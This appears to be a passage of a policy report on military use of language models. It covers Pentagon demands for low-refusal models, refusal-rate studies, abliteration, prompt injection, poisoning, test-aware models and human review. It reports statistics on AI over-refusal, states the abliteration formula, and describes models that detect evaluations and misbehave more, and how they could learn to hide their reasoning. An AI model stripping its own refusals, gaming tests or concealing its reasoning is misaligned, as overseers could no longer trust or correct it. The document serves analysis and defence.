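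Proportionality is harder to score. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, made a start by having three leading models act as agents in a multi-turn simulated conflict. Drinkall measured how often they chose civilian targets and dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military, as well as the average and maximum simulated civilian harm they tolerated. Researchers can use these measures to compare models, but a casualty figure isn't enough to determine whether an attack was lawful, because the law weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Shoker and Dorsey object more generally to systems that turn such judgements into numerical thresholds.

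They also argue that testing the model alone is not enough, because its effect depends on the data, the screen, the officers, the chain of command and the pace of work. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to check a target. A realistic test would give officers a list with known errors and only as much time as they would have in a war, then count the errors they miss. If the model wrongly marked 50 people and the officers caught 80% of the mistakes, ten people would still be wrongly marked.

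Such tests could also support the use of military AI. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center says it is plausible that AI will reduce mistaken targeting, and describes systems that pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or symbols on humanitarian sites. People misidentify targets too, so a fair test would compare officers with and without the system on the same cases. A language model that chooses targets poorly might still be useful for flagging possible mistakes in targets that people have chosen.

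Developers can fairly reply that their public models forbid this use, and that they can't reproduce every army's procedures. Shoker and Dorsey therefore want states to prove, before deploying a system, that it can operate within the law, with companies providing the information they need. The Pentagon may already run such tests in secret, but its public record is not encouraging. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works on reducing harm to civilians, shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. The department says the centre developed a layer of civilian information for Maven and an AI assistant that, in an Army exercise, reportedly cut the time needed to validate that information by 97%. Nobody outside the department has verified this, and the time saved doesn't show how many mistakes staff found.

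## The Pentagon's request for models that rarely refuse

Contract papers from early 2026 show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses. A soldier can try a jailbreak when a commercial model refuses to answer a question, but the Pentagon is a large enough customer to ask the developer for fewer refusals.

### The contract papers

The documents were released through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), they concern a 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, for OpenAI to build prototypes for the armed forces. An amended version, labelled P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

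The document gives the purpose as work on "national security problem sets", but it doesn't explain the phrase or list the requests that the models should stop refusing. Those could range from questions about explosives for a bomb disposal course to ranking targets for airstrikes, which the public version of ChatGPT declined to do when The Intercept asked.

OpenAI says that the department proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract leaves it out. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. Both sides also signed another document on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI,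 and said days later that that version was not final.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since officials sometimes send out the wrong file and a false denial would be easy to expose if the final contract came out. But neither side has released that contract. The department's denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only "active" contracts, which would exclude a version that had since been replaced. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but that doesn't affect what the documents contain. OpenAI itself says the department asked for minimal refusals, so there is no real dispute on the most important point.

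It is unclear what OpenAI agreed to instead. On 27 February it signed a further amendment that allowed the military to use its models on classified networks. The amendment has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the government also blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section. The readable parts allow OpenAI to send engineers to work alongside combatant commands.

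In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says that it does not supply models with "guardrails off", that it keeps full control of its safeguards, and that it runs the models in the cloud, where it can update classifiers and its cleared staff can monitor use. These arrangements are compatible with a low refusal rate. For example, a developer could train a model to answer questions about airstrikes and still use a classifier to block mass surveillance. Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. That may be right, but the phrase refers only to how often a model declines requests, and safeguards also include logs and access rules.

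### When a refusal is the failure

The Pentagon had a reasonable case for its request. Soldiers work with violence, and many have to study terrorism to stop it. A bomb disposal officer might photograph an unfamiliar device and ask a model how its trigger works. A consumer product has good reason to refuse, because it can't tell the officer from a bomber, but the refusal would leave the officer without help when it is urgently needed.

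The chance of a refusal also grows with the length of a task. An agent with an independent 5% chance of refusing each of ten steps has about a 40% chance of refusing at least one, by the same arithmetic as for repeated attacks. A refusal rate that would only irritate a chatbot user could therefore make an agent useless for planning.

Unlike a wrong answer, a refusal is obvious to the user, so the officer who gets one can call a colleague. If the model answers confidently and wrongly, the officer may cut the wrong wire. The case for fewer refusals therefore depends partly on how good the extra answers are.

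### How often models refuse military questions

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, and they conclude that armed forces need models built for military use. Defense One (2026) describes WarClaw, one of EdgeRunner's products, and the company's pitch that its models can run without an internet connection.

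Researchers asked US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The veterans wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The researchers tested 31 public models and three of their own on these questions, searched each reply for typical refusal phrases, and had another model classify the replies that contained one. A reply could be classified as a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or a statement that the model lacked the information. They counted blank replies separately, since these probably came from filters that a military customer could have removed.

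The table shows selected results as percentages of replies. It leaves out the few cases in which a model lacked the information.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 60.3 |
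| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.2 |

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates don't show how often a model refuses in ordinary work. Most GenAI.mil users probably never ask such questions. Because the questions are secret, outsiders also can't judge whether they are as common as the company says. Comparisons between models are more useful, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet is far too wide for the choice of questions alone to explain. If OpenAI's models behaved like this when the Pentagon was negotiating, that would help explain why refusals came up.

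Refusals were rare in a second study, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. One is about the limits on an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The best models chose the correct option about 95% of the time. GPT-5 Mini scored 94.3%, so it can have refused very few of these questions, but it refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's test.

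The two results are consistent given the questions each test used. Johns and colleagues screened theirs to remove violent wording, and a question about a rule is easier to answer safely than a request for help with an attack. They also counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, which may explain why DeepSeek R1 had refusals in nine of their twelve categories even though it refused least often of the public models in EdgeRunner's test.

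Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small Llama 3 8B refused to answer questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". A model that reacts to single words will refuse a lawyer who wants to prevent an unlawful attack as readily as someone who wants to commit one. Johns and colleagues argue that rare refusals still matter because they cluster around the most serious decisions.

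### The price of removing refusals

An army with an open-weight model can remove its refusals without the developer's agreement. FitzGerald and colleagues removed them from their own EdgeRunner 20B, which they had built on an open model from OpenAI. Training for military use had not removed the original model's refusals, and EdgeRunner 20B had answered only 3% of the veterans' questions before this change.

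The method, abliteration, starts by running a model on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, then averaging its internal values for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction, r, that is associated with refusing. The researchers scale r to length one, written r̂, and change each matrix W that adds to the model's internal state:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The new matrix W′ cannot add anything in the direction r̂, so the model is much less likely to refuse. In practice, software tries thousands of settings for how strongly to apply the change in each layer.

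A moderate setting raised the share of questions answered from 3% to 69.5%, and scores on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%. A stronger setting raised the share to 93.1%, but scores on the other tasks fell by 14.3%, and by 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft. The researchers read some of the new errors and found no pattern. The model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often.

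Suppose EdgeRunner 20B originally gets 80% of its answers right, and the losses on other tasks also apply to the veterans' questions. For every 100 questions, the moderate setting produces about 54 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and leaves the rest unanswered. The stronger setting produces about 64 right answers and 29 wrong ones. It therefore gives the officer roughly ten more correct answers and 14 more errors, with nothing to distinguish them.

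FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that the long-term solution is a model whose later training never teaches it to refuse military questions. They would keep other safety training, such as training against harassment or revealing personal details. Such a model would suit their business, but their results do support the argument that abliteration is a poor substitute. Their experiments don't show that a purpose-built model would avoid the loss of accuracy, because they did not build one.

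### What is left when users meet few refusals

If a model answers nearly everything an authorised user asks, that user has little reason to jailbreak it. The implications of this are inferred from how the safeguards work, not from a test.

Suppose the library gives its cataloguers a version of the chatbot that reveals endings, because they need them for their notes. The cataloguers don't need to jailbreak it, but neither does a thief who steals a cataloguer's password. The public version would have refused the thief, and repeated attempts to get around the refusals could have alerted the staff. On the cataloguers' version, the thief could ask 40 questions about endings without standing out, because cataloguers ordinarily ask that many in a morning.

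Control then depends on who can log in, what the logs record and who approves the result. The library can give the special version only to cataloguers, and the Pentagon can likewise keep a low-refusal model away from most of GenAI.mil's users. Logs are more useful if software can compare a request with the user's job, since a question about explosives is routine from a bomb disposal officer but unusual from a payroll clerk. Neither measure does much to stop deliberate misuse by an officer whose job justifies the access and the request.

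Human approval is the last check, and it may be weaker than it looks. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users' judgement. A former senior military official told the publication that after about two weeks of any conflict, planners run out of prepared targets and commanders demand more. An officer who rejects the model's suggestions at that point slows the supply of new targets that commanders are demanding.

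Retraining a model to comply more readily may also make it more likely to follow planted instructions. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has some chance of refusing a hidden order to send classified files to a stranger, and the retraining could remove that chance. The effect would probably be smaller for an order to leave a report out of a summary, because that order looks harmless and refusal training never covered it.

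Earlier results suggest that how often a model refuses is only loosely linked to how easily it can be hijacked. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost the same share of the veterans' questions, 39.2% and 38.0%. In Gray Swan's second competition, planted text succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude and 8.5% against Gemini. A developer can therefore make a model that is fairly willing to discuss war and still hard to hijack. But this evidence compares only two models across two unrelated studies. A proper test would give the same planted text to two versions of one model, one with its refusals and one without.

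The Pentagon does want strong refusals for everyone else. In *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, Stassis (2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying in June that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about models that could become weapons. The Pentagon can consistently want one model that refuses strangers and another that answers soldiers. But a model that answers soldiers this freely is worth stealing, and FitzGerald and colleagues say such models need state-of-the-art security even if they contain only public information.

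### The January strategy

The request to OpenAI followed a change of policy. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. The strategy also calls for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and it gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. That language lifts a developer's formal prohibitions, and a low refusal rate keeps the model from blocking the same uses in practice. OpenAI and the department signed their February document four weeks after the strategy was issued.

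The argument about speed is sound for much of the department's use of AI. If a model makes a mistake in a draft report to Congress, someone corrects it. But the strategy applies the same principle to agents that help with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), where an error may be impossible to correct.

The strategy also requires the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. This would bring in better models and fixes for known jailbreaks sooner, but it leaves little time for the tests Franco recommends running on each version. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, and a new board can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Officials must measure how fast they deploy AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions,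 and they must set benchmarks for models' "objectivity". The published text doesn't require them to measure how often models are wrong or how easily an enemy could manipulate them, though a classified annex may.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion, describes the dispute over the new contract language. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to "all lawful uses". It refused, and on 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. These actions were separate from the export-control order in June.

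Two courts have reached opposite conclusions under different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge pointed out that the government was still discussing sensitive work with the company, which does not suggest a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

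Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear it.

Under the majority's reasoning, a developer's control over refusals is itself a security risk. To an officer, a refusal that the developer trained openly looks the same as one it added secretly to hamper an operation. But OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safeguards on its classified models and can update the classifiers, which gives it much the same power. The department may trust OpenAI more. An army that didn't want to depend on trust would have to run the model itself and test every version before use.

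### Officials' concerns about Grok

Some officials have instead worried that a model refuses too little. xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic rejected. A report by the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, found in Grok "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the newspaper that Grok was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on.

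The Pentagon's responsible-AI team circulated internal memos about Grok's safety. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, resigned in early 2026. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said he left partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, but Johnson did not give that reason publicly. A Pentagon spokesman said the department was excited to have xAI on board.

The behavior that officials called unsafe compliance overlaps with what the contract clause asked OpenAI to provide. In EdgeRunner's test, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model except DeepSeek R1. Officials also found Grok's compliance useful in war games, where Grok was good at playing the enemy. A compliant model is valuable when the right person is asking, but Grok's reviewers doubted that its safeguards were strong enough for when someone else is.

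### How the department tests its models

The Pentagon knew that safeguards on commercial models can fail two years before GenAI.mil opened. In 2023 Alvaro Velasquez, a programme manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, said that researchers he funded had completely bypassed the guardrails of language models. They got ChatGPT to explain how to make a bomb. Velasquez told an industry conference that such models were "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend" (The Washington Times, 2023). The same week, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that most commercial systems built on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. Both statements are about models that are long out of date.

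The department has since tried having people who know the work test the models. In January 2025 it announced a red-teaming pilot in military medicine, in which clinicians and other health staff looked for faults in language models that summarised clinical notes or gave medical advice. Doctors can recognise a dangerous dose that a security specialist would overlook, so this kind of test can find bad answers as well as jailbreaks. SABER, a DARPA programme, aims to build a red team for battlefield AI, especially autonomous vehicles. Its results may be of little use in judging a chatbot that summarises intelligence.

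The public figures for GenAI.mil measure only how much people use it. Under the 2025 contracts, all four companies agreed to help assess risk by running exercises that forecast the dangers of their own future models. Khlaaf calls this a conflict of interest. A developer has little reason to look hard for faults that could lose it a contract, even though it knows its models best.

The contract wording OpenAI has published requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to be rigorously tested under realistic conditions. It doesn't mention language models that only summarise reports or suggest which target an officer should look at first.

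## An Australian Army Research Centre argument against high-stakes use

Jamie Freestone, a philosopher of autonomous systems, thinks armies should not use language models for high-stakes tasks, however well they test them, because the models are given instructions in ordinary language, which causes misunderstandings even between soldiers trained to avoid them.

Freestone makes the case in a short article, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?*, and at greater length in a paper, *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026). Freestone works at the Australian National University and was a fellow of the Centre in 2024–25, according to the Centre's profile, *Jamie Freestone*. Both texts carry a disclaimer that the views are the author's and not necessarily those of the Army. Official policy is more permissive. The Australian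 Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which cover the most advanced models and their use in war, require controls in proportion to the risk but do not ban high-stakes uses.

### The argument

Freestone's argument has three main premises:

1. Ordinary language is ambiguous, depends on context and puts no limit on what someone can type.
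2. People will therefore always be able to trick a system that takes commands in ordinary language.
3. High-stakes tasks cannot tolerate a system that people can always trick.

Freestone concludes that armies should use these systems only for low-stakes tasks.

Freestone begins the first premise with biology. Bees in a hive are close relatives, so they have little reason to deceive each other about where the pollen is, whereas a threatened cat makes itself look bigger. People talk to allies and rivals, and Freestone argues that human language evolved for both honesty and deception. Human language also leaves a lot unsaid. A reader who asks a librarian for "her new one" expects the librarian to remember which author they were discussing. In a programming language, each symbol has one meaning and the programmer has to spell everything out. Programmers once hoped to instruct computers in everyday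 English, but it was too ambiguous.

Armies have struggled with the same problem. Freestone cites the Charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg, where vague orders led to disaster. Modern forces use phonetic alphabets and brevity codes, read messages back to the sender, and write orders under five fixed headings, from "situation" to "command and signal". These formats are more precise than conversation but less precise than computer code, because soldiers still fill gaps from their training. Freestone finds it ironic that standardised documents make an army's files easy for a language model to search, but the model accepts any wording and so brings back the imprecision that the formats were meant to remove.

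Freestone supports the second premise mainly with jailbreaks and prompt injection, and adds that agents make the problem worse. An agent asked to book a flight for "next Wednesday, some time around 7" has to turn that into exact commands for a website, and it may choose the wrong Wednesday. Agents that write to each other can also pass on a malicious prompt, much as computers spread a virus.

Australian forces rate the consequences of a failure as insignificant, minor, moderate, major or catastrophic. Freestone counts the first two as low stakes and the rest as high. Freestone wants the Army to use the models for low-stakes tasks, such as summarising, translating, searching internal databases and office work, because the gains are "too great to ignore". Freestone also argues that agents should not issue orders, operate a user's computer or communicate with each other, and that a person should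 approve any output that could lead to action.

### Ambiguity and the causes of jailbreaks

Ambiguity explains misunderstood orders well but jailbreaks poorly. In the short article's example of prompt injection, a long text contains a hidden instruction to ignore everything else and explain how to make napalm. The instruction is unambiguous, and the attack works because the model follows it when it should have treated it as part of the document.

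Precise languages can have the same weakness. Freestone acknowledges in an endnote that SQL injection exploits a shared channel for data and instructions, even though every database command has an exact meaning. But Freestone argues that ordinary language makes the problem worse because it is open-ended and amateurs can use it. This argument is fair and fits Wei and colleagues' explanation of jailbreaks, since developers can't train a model to refuse every possible wording of a request.

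But training still matters a great deal. The agents in Gray Swan's second competition all took instructions in ordinary language, so that can't be why some models were many times harder to hijack than others.

The cause determines which remedies will work. Freestone recommends "back briefing", in which the model restates a request in its own words before acting. This would catch the mistake about which Wednesday was meant, but it would not stop a jailbreak, because the attacker would confirm the request. It would also miss text planted in a report if the model restated the analyst's request before reading the report.

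Unambiguous code can also fail disastrously if its instructions are wrong. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software that stopped the battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991.

### Whether someone will trick the system

Freestone says that armies must assume attackers will compromise these systems at some point. The formal results described earlier support only the weaker claim that a successful prompt exists under certain assumptions. An attacker still has to find that prompt and get it to the model, and the result has to go unnoticed.

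An attacker's chance of success therefore depends on the number of attempts. If each planted document has an independent 0.5% chance of fooling an assistant, the chance that at least one works is about 5% after ten documents and over 99% after a thousand. Freestone's assumption is reasonable for an assistant that reads the open web during a war, but probably too pessimistic for one that reads only the army's own maintenance manuals.

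An enemy can trick people too, yet armies still give them high-stakes tasks. Freestone answers that people belong to a network of trust. A soldier who lies may feel guilty or face a court martial, and a model can't. That is a reason to trust a soldier's honesty, but a forged pass can still fool an honest sentry. Freestone also predicts that people are harder to persuade than current models, but notes that researchers have not compared them directly.

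A better reason to hold models to a stricter standard is that thousands of staff may use the same one. A document that fools one assistant will probably fool many others, whereas a forged letter has to fool each officer separately.

### When a summary is high-stakes

Freestone says errors in summaries and translations have relatively minor consequences, "at least in terms of their first-order effects". But a commander who relies on a bad summary may make a catastrophic decision.

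The same is true of translation. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute described an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In her account, a model mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list before someone caught the mistake.

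Freestone could fairly reply that translating intercepted messages is operational work, which the recommendation excludes. But a summary written for a weekly briefing can end up in a planner's file. Freestone also accepts an agent that sorts information into important and unimportant, reasoning that at worst it would hide something important or promote something trivial. In the earlier port example, an error of the first kind hid the ferries.

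Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI*, an Australian opinion piece, adds that officers exercise their judgement when they work out an answer from military doctrine, and that a model's answer spares them this effort. An officer who has not thought through the conditions an answer depends on is less likely to notice when those conditions no longer hold.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Admin Tools Pose a Threat to National Security* goes further and warns that even coding and IT support can put infrastructure at risk. That is true of some office work, but an army that treated all of it as dangerous could give little attention to the uses that matter most. It would be more practical to rate each summary by the most serious decision someone might base on it without reading the originals. Summaries of canteen contracts would usually be low-stakes, unlike summaries of activity at an enemy port.

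### Errors that need no attacker

Models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to trick them. Suppose three readers ask the library's chatbot when a novel came out, and it answers 1934 twice and 1936 once. Its answers can vary because the software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. All three may also be wrong, because the model can produce a plausible date without looking it up. Khlaaf calls such inventions an inherent property of these models.

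Freestone mentions invented facts, but the argument about trickery doesn't cover them, because a model could resist every attack and still make things up. The remedies also differ, since a filter designed to detect jailbreaks will not flag a false date. Asking the question several times can reveal inconsistency, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Someone has to check a reliable source to catch that kind of mistake.

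CNAS cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations that its own written reasoning contradicted, so some false answers are not simple mistakes. Language models may also be weak at planning. A Military Strategy Magazine article that discusses experiments with an army staff at the US Army War College expresses doubt that the models are yet suitable for operational and strategic planning.

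### Closed networks, fixed formats and permissions

An army could accept much of this criticism and still argue that it can make high-stakes use safe enough, for example by running the model on a closed network so that outsiders can't prompt it directly. This removes many attackers, but the model still reads documents from outside, and insiders can still reach it.

An attack can also begin before the model reaches the network. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that an enemy could plant text on websites that developers use for training, or corrupt the work of the people who rate a model's answers. Armies normally require suppliers to trace every part of a critical system, but nobody can trace all the data and labour behind a commercial model. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armies may need separate military models, but point out that these would still be inaccurate.

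Fixed formats narrow what people can type. A form might accept only a date and a grid reference, and ordinary software could reject anything else. Freestone warns that this sacrifices the flexibility that makes language models useful, and that jailbreaks remain possible. As evidence, Freestone cites a technique that disguised a malicious prompt as a policy file written in XML, a structured format. The technique shows that a model may follow text because it looks official, but not that a strict form would fail. Such a form is vulnerable wherever it accepts free text, such as in a "remarks" box.

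Fixed outputs help in a similar way. An assistant that can answer only "urgent" or "routine" can't leak a secret document in its reply. But planted text can still make it choose the wrong word.

Permissions limit the damage once an attack has worked. Freestone recommends giving each system access only to what its user's rank or clearance allows. Designs such as CaMeL restrict actions further, though they don't stop an attack from changing the wording of a summary. CNAS warns that, in the longer term, better models increase the pressure to relax such limits. A model that analyses intelligence well is more useful with more data, and one that plans well is more useful when connected to command systems. An army may therefore approve a system with narrow permissions and then gradually widen them through requests that each seem reasonable.

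### Human approval

Most armed forces say that a person will approve any important decision. How much this helps depends on how many errors that person catches. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases. If the officer who approves its answers misses one error in ten, 0.5% of decisions will be wrong. If the officer has grown used to correct answers and misses half the errors, 2.5% will be wrong.

There is good reason to expect officers to become less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that this bias weakens the human judgement on which compliance with the law of war depends. A Defense One article describes Wharton research in which people relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, and a Princeton paper in which a chatbot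 made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. As reported, these findings concern users in general. Trained officers might do better, but they might also do worse when tired and short of time.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that officers who repeatedly defer to a system may lose the ability to do the analysis themselves. Human approval could therefore become less effective over the years even if the model stayed the same.

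Armies can ease the shortage of time by adding reviewers. At the Iran war's early pace of about 340 targets a day, three 20-minute reviews per target would take 340 hours a day, or about 43 officers working eight-hour shifts. A large military could supply that many. But more time would not fix automation bias, and reviewers can't correct a summary that omits a report they never see.

### Testing for a defined task

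The Australian Department of Defence's policy requires AI to "perform reliably against well-defined use cases" and to withstand interference. This is a better standard than a high score on a general exam. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare this standard to the one in aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. A test of whether a model can solve puzzles reveals little about whether it can translate intercepted messages.

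To quantify "safe enough," Khlaaf and West also cite Safety Integrity Levels, a scale engineers use to rate safety systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and the highest in only 0.001% to 0.01%.

Showing that a system meets the highest level takes a great deal of testing. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, testers need 29 independent trials in a row without a failure. To be equally confident that it is below 0.01%, they need about 30,000. Experts would have to mark the answers, and testers might have to start again with a new version of the model. The result would also apply only to the kinds of cases tested, and an enemy would look for others.

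Some models also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. CNAS reports that in some tests of misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated in over 80% of cases that it might be under evaluation, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more. This makes tests of conduct less reliable, but it probably matters less when testing whether a translation is correct.

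Shoker and Dorsey argue that armed forces have adopted language models far faster than anyone has learned to test them for real-world risks. Freestone recommends freezing a model once it is in use, which would at least keep old test results relevant. But developers often fix jailbreaks by retraining the model, so an army that froze its model would have to rely on updated filters instead.

### Three institutes' positions

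The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, considers commercial models unfit for military targeting. Its case is broader than Freestone's because it rests on ordinary errors as well as attacks. Khlaaf argues that if Anthropic thinks its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support, because people tend to approve whatever the system recommends. This goes too far, because the evidence shows that human review is weaker than armies claim, but not that it is worthless. In Khlaaf's own example, someone caught the mistranslation.

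Khlaaf and West also reject human performance as a standard for judging these systems, because models fail in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to study a model's failures separately. But a commander choosing between a model and an exhausted analyst also needs to know which makes fewer serious mistakes.

*Off Target* takes a more favourable view of adoption. It predicts that language models will be very useful for national security, and that a lack of trust will soon limit their use more than a lack of ability. It recommends that the government fund alignment research and run exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators. It also advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another. The recommendations are those of its three writers, as CNAS takes no institutional positions.

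This approach addresses the danger that a model might pursue the wrong goal even without an attacker, which Freestone largely leaves out. However, better alignment would only partly solve the problem of deception, because a model aligned with its commander's goals can still treat a forged report as genuine. A second model may catch the forgery or make the same mistake.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published the memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, concentrates on systems already in use. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend it to make one named person accountable for each engagement involving such software and to require officers to review every AI-generated target carefully. They also call for legal reviews, better training, secure systems and readable records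 of the model's reasoning.

These safeguards are sensible, and an army could introduce some of them quickly. Making an officer accountable gives that officer a reason to check the model's work, but they may still lack the time or information to do it well. Records of a model's reasoning can also be misleading. CNAS warns that if government buyers penalise models for suspicious reasoning, developers may train them to hide it.

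The institutes agree on many of the weaknesses but differ on what an army should do until they are fixed. AI Now wants proof that a system meets established safety standards before anyone relies on it. The CNAS writers accept more risk because they also see falling behind China as a danger. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want rules for systems that officers already use to choose targets.

The sources would probably disagree about the assistant that summarises reports about the port. Freestone's rules might allow it as ordinary summarising, while AI Now would object to using a commercial model if the summaries informed targeting. CNAS might have a second developer's model check the results. The memo's rule on reviewing targets would apply only after the software had produced a target, and by then the report about the ferries might already be missing from the summary.
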